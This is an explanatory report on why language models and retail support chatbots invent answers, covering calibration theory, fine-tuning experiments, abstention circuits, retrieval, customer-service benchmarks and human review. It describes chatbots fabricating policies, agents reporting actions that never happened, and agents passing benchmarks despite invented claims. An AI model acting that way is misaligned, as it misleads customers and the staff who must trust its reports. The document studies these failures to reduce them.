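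Modern models have similar weaknesses. In OpenAI's September 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as separate letters. More training examples might not have helped it much, but spelling the word out before answering lets DeepSeek-R1 count reliably.

### Testing the link between rare facts and inventions

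Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts appeared in the training data to test how the singleton rate, the share of facts seen only once, affects errors. They first used very simple models that predict each item in a record from the one before. Each record came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a movie, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the increase the singleton rate alone would suggest, but calibration also worsened as rare facts became more common, and the theorem allows fewer errors when calibration is worse.

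Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies. If calibration forces a model to guess, making it overconfident about some true facts should reduce its inventions. They created this overconfidence by repeating a few training examples many times. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut T5-Small's hallucination rate by roughly 40%, while its accuracy when prompted for a particular fact stayed about the same.

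The effect was much weaker in GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots. Repeating facts early in training cut its hallucinations by 8 to 10%, but repeating them late in training increased its hallucinations. A model may also start bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The experiments support the theory's main prediction, but they used small, old models and tidy artificial facts. Two of the people who proposed the theory also reviewed the paper for its journal.

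### Why the bound does not make inventions inevitable

The theorems apply to any model, but they guarantee errors only when δ is small, which is mainly the case for models that have just been pretrained. A program that used a list of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never invent anything, but it would imitate its training text poorly.

In the birthday example, a model can avoid errors by abstaining, but it is then no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense. Suppose the model always replies "I don't know" when the training source always gives a date. All its probability is on a reply that the source never uses, so δ is 100%. The bound then allows an error rate of zero, which is what this model has.

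Later training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's preprint reproduces measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Worse calibration means that errors are no longer guaranteed, but it doesn't prevent them. A model that confidently gave the same wrong birthday every time would also be badly calibrated. Whether later training reduces invented answers depends on what it rewards, and common tests that give no credit for abstaining favor guessing.

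The theory also assumes that people ask the model the same mix of questions that its training data answered. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when the two differ. A shop's customers, for example, ask about the shop's rules, which may never have been in the pretraining data.

### Fine-tuning on facts new to the model

Supervised fine-tuning can also train models to answer beyond their knowledge. Suppose a writer knows that a shop allows 30 days for returns and puts that figure in an example answer. A model that has never come across the shop still gets a better training score for producing the number. It might learn the fact, but it might also learn to answer questions about returns with a confident number. Researchers had suggested this possibility for several years.

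In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known early test of this question. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions about people, places and works. To find out which facts the model already had, they asked each question many times, putting different sample questions before it. They labeled a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model never answered Hubbard County, which was correct, and its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

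The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions barely fell if training stopped before it had learned most of the unknown facts, but fell more if training continued until it had learned them all.

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned. In a simple linear model fitted to the results, accuracy on new questions started at 36.9%. Learning a training set of only known facts added 7.3 percentage points, while learning one of only unknown facts subtracted 8.3. Training on unknown facts also led to errors on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. After full training on unknown facts alone, the fine-tuned model got 56% of these right, compared with 96% when training stopped early.

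The experiment shows that learning new facts this way can be harmful, but not that the model picked up a habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues present that idea as a conjecture, and they used wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucinations. Another finding from 2024 supports the idea more directly. According to the survey of earlier work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in training. If so, training examples that answer such questions with a confident number would lead the model to answer other unfamiliar questions with confident numbers.

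Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, have since proposed a different explanation for the lost accuracy. They repeated the basic experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, and accuracy on well-known facts fell again, this time by about 15 points. They then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", built from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

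After a million new facts, the model had lost 39 points of accuracy on real places when the new facts used realistic names, and between 0 and 4 points when they used codes. The model knew nothing about either kind of name, so both should have done similar damage if it were simply learning to answer without knowledge. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model more likely to place Milan in Greece too.

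One proposed remedy, self-distillation, starts by training the model briefly on questions it can already answer and keeping a frozen copy. The model is then trained on the new facts, with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions. This cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A second remedy, for cases where the model needs to learn a style of answering but no new facts, is to update only its attention layers, which move information between words. This kept accuracy on well-known facts at 93%, compared with 78% under ordinary fine-tuning, but left the model unable to learn the new facts.

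Both remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset lowered its factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak. Self-distillation reduced the drop to 1.7 points, and another model rated the quality of its answers as no lower.

These results weaken the guessing-habit explanation for one kind of error, a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right, which is how Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination. The habit could still explain a made-up answer about a shop that was not in the model's training data. The two explanations are compatible, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on a retailer's product names and policies, many of them similar to other retailers', would have reason to worry about both.

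### Signals inside the model

When a model lacks a fact, its internal activity often contains some sign of the gap. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando et al. used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into separate patterns, and found patterns that indicate whether the model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a movie.

Ferrando et al. could make a model refuse questions about people and things it knew by artificially strengthening these patterns. They could also make it invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the patterns in a model that had only been through pretraining, but the same patterns also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training put an existing recognition mechanism to a new use. The patterns also disrupt the parts of the model that normally carry details about a name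 forward to the point where the model answers.

Anthropic reported a related mechanism in 2025, in which a "cannot answer" signal is on by default and familiar names switch it off. If a chatbot works this way, questions about partly familiar names are the risky ones. For example, a customer might ask about the repair policy of a famous shoe brand whose name appears thousands of times in the model's training data but whose repair policy never does. The name could switch off the signal even though the model lacks the answer.

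In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They mixed answerable questions with three unanswerable kinds: questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that did not contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing.

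Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible opening. Nguyen and colleagues took the top score among openings that would begin an answer and subtracted the top score among those that would begin an admission of ignorance. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6% of cases. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the scores did reflect that something was missing. But it still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

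To find which components affect whether a model answers or abstains, researchers attached an adjustable dial to each one. They trained the dials to improve that choice, while pushing them all toward "on" in one run and "off" in another. The components whose dials did not follow the push mattered to the decision, and they typically made up about 5% of the model. Those that made answering more likely tended to act in earlier layers, while those that made abstaining more likely acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

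Moderately strengthening the abstaining components lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering components had the opposite effect. Multiplying the answering components by ten almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but even multiplying the abstaining components by a thousand left many unsupported answers.

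Removing the abstaining components made the models answer more often, as expected. Removing the answering components also made them answer more often, and made them much worse at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The answering components therefore do more than push the models toward an answer.

The experiments cover only questions that the available information could not answer. This includes a case familiar to shops, where the model never receives the relevant company document, but excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a garbled citation. The circuit also concerns only whether a model answers, so it might help explain why a chatbot fails to decline a question about worn boots, but not why the reply contains a 45-day Comfort Guarantee.

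Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate program to read the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81% of the time, 12 percentage points better than the model's own preference, and it cut unnecessary refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. The program also improved decisions on two sets of questions it had not been trained on, and the method worked on models of 27 and 35 billion parameters. An earlier detector that reads a model's internal activity more broadly did almost as well, so the useful information is probably not confined to this circuit. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents a chatbot usually does not have.

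## How a company's documents and prompts let invented answers through

A shop that rents a chatbot chooses much of the text the model works from. That text is often the model's only source for the shop's own rules, which may not be in its pretraining data. If the text leaves out a rule, the model can answer with what other shops usually do.

### From the question to the answer

A customer says she wore her boots outside once and asks, "Can I send them back?" The software first turns her message into a search query. If the query uses only her question, it omits that she wore the boots, and the search will find rules for unworn shoes. Some questions need more than one search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026), a post about a Google product, gives the example of someone asking for the specifications of the server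 used in a project. The project's documents contain only the server's ID, so the software has to search again with that ID.

The search compares the query with the company's documents, either by matching words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the 698 documents of a simulated bank. Each search returned the ten best matches, so it would return ten documents even if none were useful. Results also depend on the model that writes the queries. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents its tasks required, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off found 28%.

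Many systems cut documents into shorter passages before searching them, which can separate a rule from its exception. The 30-day limit on returns might be in one passage and the exclusion of worn shoes in the next. If the search finds only the first, the chatbot may wrongly tell a customer that she can return her worn boots.

The software then assembles the prompt from the shop's instructions, the passages and the conversation. Unless the shop has added dates and labels, the model may be unable to tell which passage is current or which customers it applies to. Supplying every document doesn't solve the problem. When Shi and colleagues put the bank's whole collection into the prompt, GPT-5.2 completed about 12% of the tasks, roughly half its success rate when it searched the collection.

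Finally, the model writes the answer using the passages and what it learned in pretraining, so it could add the Comfort Guarantee at this point even if every earlier step had worked.

### Pages that do not contain the answer

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the shop resoles boots, and no page mentions repairs. The search finds pages on boot care and the return policy. The model may then promise free resoling for a year because some bootmakers offer it. Cursor's support bot similarly invented a reason for logouts that the company had not yet explained.

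In other cases the right page exists, but the search finds a similar one. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return boots she bought online, and the search finds a passage about the shop's outlet store, where customers have 60 days. The reply may match that passage and still give her the wrong deadline.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a team at Google and two universities, measured how often models answer when the passages they are given are insufficient. Their paper, *Sufficient Context*, defines passages as sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, show how a relevant passage can be insufficient, using a question about which laboratory's Room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is highly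 relevant but doesn't name the laboratory. Contradictory passages also count as insufficient, but an outdated page that plainly answers the question counts as sufficient because the definition doesn't require the answer to be true.

The researchers labeled by hand whether the passages gave enough information to answer each of 115 deliberately difficult questions. The passages were sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52, where they often mentioned the person or thing the question was about but didn't contain the answer. Five models from 2024 then answered the questions. The percentages below are shares of all questions in each group.

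| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages | Right, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

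The models declined to answer at least half of the questions they had no basis for answering, but the answers they did give were often wrong. About four in five of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to these questions were false. The groups are small, so one question shifts a figure by about two percentage points. Joren and colleagues found the same tendency in three larger collections of questions, where a model classified the passages as sufficient or insufficient.

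Passages can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions when it had no passages and 52% when it had some. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of that drop is welcome, since many passages did contain the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages, which may be harder.

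On the larger collections, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues think this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in pretraining. Some were lucky guesses, for instance on yes-or-no questions. The researchers therefore advise against having a model decline to answer every time the passages are insufficient, and suggest weighing the passages together with the model's confidence. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

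The case for letting a model answer without a supporting passage is much weaker for a shop. A model that already knows the capital of Peru can safely answer without one, but it has no comparable knowledge of a private returns policy. If it says the limit is 30 days, it is guessing, even if the answer is right. A shop could reasonably be stricter and have its chatbot decline any policy question that the shop's documents do not answer.

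Such a check seems feasible. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 examples. The Google product that Rashtchian and Juan described in June 2026 includes a component that reads the passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing, and sends the system back to search for it. They tested it on 824 questions about a collection of 2,676 documents, with three unrelated collections added to distract it. It answered 90.1% correctly, according to a model that compared its replies with the reference answers. That figure doesn't separate inventions from refusals among the other answers. Further searching also can't help when the documents don't contain the answer, for example because nobody has written a repairs policy.

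### Conflicts, false assumptions and pressure to answer

A company's documents may contradict each other. For example, a shop's returns page may allow 30 days for returns, while a page from an old holiday promotion still allows 45. If the search finds both, the model may answer from one without mentioning the other. Anyone who checks the answer against that page will find nothing wrong, even if the page is out of date.

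Sometimes the customer's question contains the error. For example, a customer asks, "How do I claim the student discount on these boots?" when the shop doesn't offer one. The search finds a page about discount codes, and the model explains where to enter a student code, which confirms the customer's mistaken belief that the discount exists.

The shop's instructions can also lead the chatbot to invent answers. If they tell it to resolve every query and never pass customers to staff, it can follow them on the resoling question only by making up an answer.

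In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) ran a small test of three OpenAI models, with ten questions of each kind. Without any instruction to abstain, GPT-4o-mini answered all ten questions whose two sources contradicted each other, and three of the ten whose passage was on the right subject but lacked the answer. It answered one of ten questions that were simply unanswerable, but five of ten when the prompt also demanded a confident reply. GPT-5-mini responded similarly to pressure on SimpleQA, when told that abstaining would earn no credit. Hintsanen counted each of these GPT-4o-mini answers as a hallucination because the model should have abstained. That label is harsh for the conflict cases, where the model chose between two real sources.

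There is less evidence on false assumptions. Joren and colleagues deliberately left questions with false premises out of one of their collections. In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, a customer claimed that all her disputed transactions had been approved and asked for the money, although the system had reported that a dispute was still under review. Many agents (models that can also act, for example by changing an account) paid without checking. Shi and colleagues attributed about 4% of failures to trusting customers too readily, but only some tasks included claims of this kind. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests the problem more directly. Of its 132 customer-service cases, 12 involve a customer whose mistaken memory contradicts the company's records.

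### An instruction to abstain and a gate on the answer

Hintsanen also tested two measures that require no retraining. One was an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a gate, a program that checks an answer before releasing it. The gate calculates

support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where each of the three scores runs from 0 to 1. To get A, the model answers the question three times, and A is the share of answers that agree with the majority. P measures how much the answer's wording stays the same when the question is rephrased. C is the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55, so the three scores must add up to at least 1.35.

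The test had 50 questions, 10 answerable and 40 that called for abstention. The table gives hallucination rates as shares of all 50.

| Model | Neither measure | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

With both measures, the rate was between 0% and 4%, but they also led GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to each decline one of the ten answerable questions.

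Nearly all of the reduction in hallucinations came from the instruction. Adding the gate to it prevented one more hallucination, by GPT-3.5-turbo, and none by the other two models. Used alone, the gate let through seven of the ten conflict cases for both GPT-4o models. A model that picks one of two contradictory pages tends to repeat its choice and use the page's own words, so it scores well. In these cases the three scores were at least 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, so they added up to at least 1.39, just enough to pass.

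The gate was more useful when a model did not always follow the instruction to abstain. In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text. When told to abstain, GPT-3.5-turbo did so on only 62, while the gate blocked all 100 of its answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on every question with the instruction alone, so the gate may add little to a recent model that follows instructions well.

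This is encouraging but weak evidence. Hintsanen wrote the 50 questions by hand, tested only 2023 and 2024 models from one company, and tried only one wording of the instruction. A system that makes no mistakes on 40 unanswerable questions could still have a true failure rate of about 7%. The combination also needs about 22 model calls per question, which would be expensive for a busy support desk. The instruction alone costs almost nothing, so a shop could try it first and perhaps pass to staff any questions the chatbot declines.

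### When the right page is in the prompt

A model can receive the right page and still add to it or contradict it. The Air Canada chatbot, whatever software it ran on, linked to a page that contradicted its reply. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that language models often introduce unsupported information even when they have a text to work from. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved passages.) *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), from the same project, includes a leaderboard with hallucination rates from 6.3% of responses for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer models have replaced most of those listed, so the rates mainly describe older models.

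Longer answers give a chatbot more room to add unsupported claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave two small models documents and questions that called for detailed replies. The documents supported about 84% of the claims Qwen3-4B made, but only 47% of its answers were free of unsupported claims. For MiMo-7B the figures were 85% and 35%. Training to reduce unsupported claims raised the share of fully supported answers to about 80% for both models, though their answers contained about half as many claims. A shop can get some of the same benefit by instructing its chatbot to keep replies short.

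Results from October 2026 look much better. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B hallucinated in 3.29% of its answers to questions about news articles, and in 1.02% after targeted training. However, the model that graded these answers had also provided the reward during training. On human-labeled answers from RAGTruth, this grader missed 35% of the question-and-answer responses that contained an invention, and 29% of the responses it flagged contained none. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower.

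Larger models make different mistakes as graders. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost 99% of the RAGTruth responses with unsupported content, but more than half of the responses it flagged had none. A company that blocked every answer such a model flagged would withhold many good ones, and sending them all to staff would create a lot of unnecessary reading.

### Following company policy in simulated customer service

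Many support chatbots can now issue refunds and change bookings as well as answer questions. Researchers test these chatbots with a written policy, a database and a customer played by another language model. On one such test, which uses an airline's policy manual, Claude Fable 5 had the best score on October 29, 2026, at 79.9%, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* (2026).

Shi and colleagues' bank is harder because agents have to find the policy themselves. A typical task requires about 19 documents and nine or ten actions. In March 2026 the best agent completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks. The best agent completed 39.7% when given exactly the documents each task needed, and the average with no documents was about 2%. By the start of December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed the top agent, Qwen3.8 Max, at 51.3%, which is about twice the best score in March but still means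 it fails almost half the time.

An agent can fail these tests without inventing anything, for example by doing two things in the wrong order or choosing a savings account with a lower interest rate than the customer could have had. It can also invent something and pass. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes the original version if the database ends up in the right state and its replies include the required information, so it could mention an invented Comfort Guarantee and still pass. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks themselves have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

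*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also checked whether agents followed the required process. Its 120 tasks cover banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated services, where an agent may have to explain a customer's rights, obtain consent or avoid unsupported promises. Across seven models, agents reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but they reached it and followed the required process in only 13.8%. Even the best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7%.

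Many of those failures were omissions, such as leaving out a required notice, so the 13.8% does not measure honesty. A language model graded part of the process, and its verdicts matched an expert's on 88% of the runs used to develop it. The result does show that a company checking only whether refunds and disputes went through would miss most of the policy violations.

Tests aimed at false statements are beginning to appear. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents already in use. Its tests check whether an agent promised compensation that the policy does not allow, reported an action that never took place, or stated a delivery status without looking it up. For a shop concerned about invented answers, these checks are much more useful than a task-completion score.

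Simulated customers are probably too cooperative, a tendency that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". When a real customer insists that an employee promised her a refund, a chatbot might falsely confirm it more often than the published scores suggest.

### What better search would fix

A rough estimate from Joren and colleagues' 115 questions suggests that better retrieval would have reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers much more than GPT-4o's. Claude answered about 18% of all the questions wrongly with the passages it was given. If the passages had always contained enough information to answer the question, and Claude's error rate on such questions had stayed the same, that would have fallen to about 3%. GPT-4o's rate would have fallen only from 14% to 13%. GPT-4o already declined most questions it could not answer, so better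 passages would mainly have given it more right answers. The estimate assumes that the questions with enough information and those without were equally hard, which may not be true.

Retrieval therefore removes the need to guess only when the company has written the rule down and the search finds it. The search can return an outdated page as easily as a current one. Even with the right page, the model can still add a detail that isn't there or accept a customer's mistaken assumption. The shop can deal with some of this itself by writing the missing repairs page, deleting the old holiday promotion and allowing the chatbot to say that it does not know.

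## What staff catch when they review chatbot answers

Chatbots invent some answers even when they have good documents and sensible instructions, and then only the company's staff can stop them. Staff can approve drafts before customers see them, or check a sample of sent answers. They can also take over doubtful conversations and correct the company's documents when someone finds an error.

### What each arrangement can prevent

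If an employee must approve each answer before the chatbot sends it, the employee can delete the Comfort Guarantee before the customer with the worn boots reads it. But every customer then has to wait for a person, and the shop pays for that person's time on every answer, including the good ones.

Handover brings in a person only when something marks a conversation as doubtful, such as a search that found nothing or a customer who is getting angry. If that warning comes before the false answer, handover protects the customer as well as approval does. Often there is no warning; for example, a customer who has been wrongly promised a full refund has no reason to sound angry.

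Monitoring comes too late for the customer whose answer is sampled, although the shop can still write to her before she posts the boots. It is more useful for finding inventions that the chatbot repeats. If a missing or faulty page caused the invention, correcting the documents can protect later customers. A clear page on worn shoes might well stop the chatbot from inventing the Comfort Guarantee, but it would do little if the model already had the right page and added to it anyway.

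To see how much these arrangements differ, assume that a chatbot sends 10,000 answers a day, that 1% of them contain an invention, and that reviewers recognize 70% of the inventions they read. None of these figures comes from a measurement.

The chatbot then produces 100 inventions a day. If staff review every draft before it is sent, they catch 70 and miss 30. If they instead read a random 2% of answers after they are sent, all 100 inventions reach customers. Staff see 200 answers, about two of which contain an invention, and find 1.4 inventions on an average day.

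A repeated invention is easier to find. Suppose the chatbot tells 20 customers about the Comfort Guarantee in one day. Each of those answers has a 2% chance of being in the sample and a 70% chance of recognition once it is there. The chance that staff find at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.7)^20 ≈ 25%

If the chatbot continues at that rate, staff will take three or four days to find the guarantee, and by then an average of about 71 customers will have read about it. This estimate assumes that staff have a new chance of recognizing an invention each time they read it. If instead nobody on the team could ever recognize 30% of inventions, because nobody there knows the relevant rule, the chance of finding a given invention that day falls only to 23%. But staff will never find that 30%, however long they go on sampling.

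The table changes one input, the share of inventions that reviewers recognize.

| Share recognized | Inventions reaching customers per day, every draft approved | Inventions found per day, 2% sample | Chance of finding, that day, an invention told to 20 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 70% | 30 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 30% |

### How many errors reviewers notice

Published figures on how often shop or airline staff catch invented answers are hard to find. The best evidence on a similar job comes from clinics, where software drafts replies to patients' written questions and a doctor edits them before they go out.

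Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. The doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians. That puts them in the top row of the table.

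Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug, and only five doctors flagged it. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. At least a fifth therefore edited each draft but left the error in. One doctor caught all four errors. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

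An earlier study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), examined chatbot drafts and how strongly they influence the people who edit them. Six cancer doctors in Boston answered questions from invented patients, first on their own and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. Each doctor handled 26 of the 100 questions. The doctors judged that an unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was.

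The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to what the doctors had written unaided. Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They may have agreed more because they were adopting GPT-4's assessment in place of their own, so the rise isn't necessarily an improvement. The study did not measure how many errors the editing removed, so there is no recognition rate to compare with the one from Biro and colleagues.

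Review works much better in at least one kind of medical writing. *For the record*, a review of software that listens to appointments and drafts notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer had probably taken part in the conversation and knew what the note should contain. Omissions were still hard to spot, since nothing on the screen marks where a sentence is missing.

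Programmers did about as badly as the primary care doctors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were "silent", meaning the code still passed the automatic checks that participants could see. Participants knew these checks covered only the basics, and they found and fixed 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

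A shop's reviewers have an easier job than doctors in some respects. They can check "45 days" against the returns page in a few seconds, whereas a doctor has to reason from symptoms. Half of the planted medical errors were failures to recognize an emergency, so the doctor had to notice what the answer left out, while an invented guarantee appears in the answer itself.

Other differences suggest that staff would catch fewer errors. Errors appeared in 4 of 18 drafts in the simulation, and Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 good drafts had already dulled the doctors' attention. A shop's reviewer would read about 99 good answers for every invented one. Doctors also have years of training, while a new airline employee may know few of the fare rules. A reviewer with a short policy open beside the draft could plausibly catch 70% of invented answers, but someone checking an airline's fares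 from memory would probably catch fewer.

### Why a reviewer approves a false answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it independently. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Approving the Comfort Guarantee would be an error of commission. If a shop's software marks suspicious answers and a reviewer misses a false one because it was unmarked, that is an error of omission.

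The bias gets worse when a system has performed well in the past. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking a system's work until it had proved reliable: "then I become mindless." Reviewers may not notice this happening. In the experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed a silent fault, so a supervisor will learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

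Time pressure has a similar effect, and some of it is rational. In a model by Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, checking works like a search, so each extra minute finds less than the one before. Checking is worth the time only when the error rate is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, c is the number of minutes an undetected error costs later, and R is the time needed to repair one. Suppose that finding an invented policy takes 2 minutes, repairing the answer takes 3, and sorting out the consequences of a missed one takes 603, about ten hours. The threshold is then 2/600, or 0.33%. With inventions in 1% of drafts, the best plan is to check each draft for about 2.2 minutes. That catches two thirds of the inventions and lets 33 of the daily 100 through. Even a careful, well-informed reviewer stops there, because further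 checking costs more than it saves.

The result depends on whose losses the shop counts. If it counts only 200 minutes of its own staff's time for each missed invention, and leaves out the customer's wasted afternoon and lost refund, the threshold rises above 1% and, under the model, the shop should check no answers.

A reviewer who overestimates the chatbot will also check too little. If she believes it invents things in 0.1% of drafts when the real figure is 1%, then in the model she stops checking and all 100 inventions go out. She looks very productive because the time she saves is visible immediately, while the errors surface later. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs, not on people. When told the true error rate, the AI passed no wrong figures. When told a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong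 figure in 22.5% of briefs.

Some reviewers could not have caught the error because they didn't have the actual policy. Someone reviewing the Cursor bot's emails about the logouts could perhaps only have judged whether a one-device rule sounded plausible, and plenty of software does limit the number of devices. A reviewer in that position needs permission to delay the answer and enough time to check the policy.

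### Sources, highlights and planted errors

Showing the source beside the answer is the obvious remedy, and experiments support it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when answers came with sources, people relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones. The researchers warn that junk sources and broken links would presumably not help. For a shop, the source should be the dated sentence from the returns page, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search the page. An answer with no source would then stand out, which would help reviewers catch the Comfort Guarantee in particular.

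Highlighting saves time, but its effect on accuracy depends on the quality of the highlights. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that marks the facts in a question that support each step of a model's answer. People checking 240 answers with these marks took nearly 25% less time. The paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

*The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) tested the effect of incorrect highlights. The researchers colored passages by how likely they were to be hallucinations, reversed the labels on 10 of 20 samples, and warned participants that the colors could be wrong. Accuracy was 78.6% on the samples with reversed labels, lower than on those with correct labels, but across all 20 samples it was not clearly lower than with ordinary highlighting. The test was small, but a company that highlights doubtful claims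 should expect reviewers to check the rest of the text less carefully.

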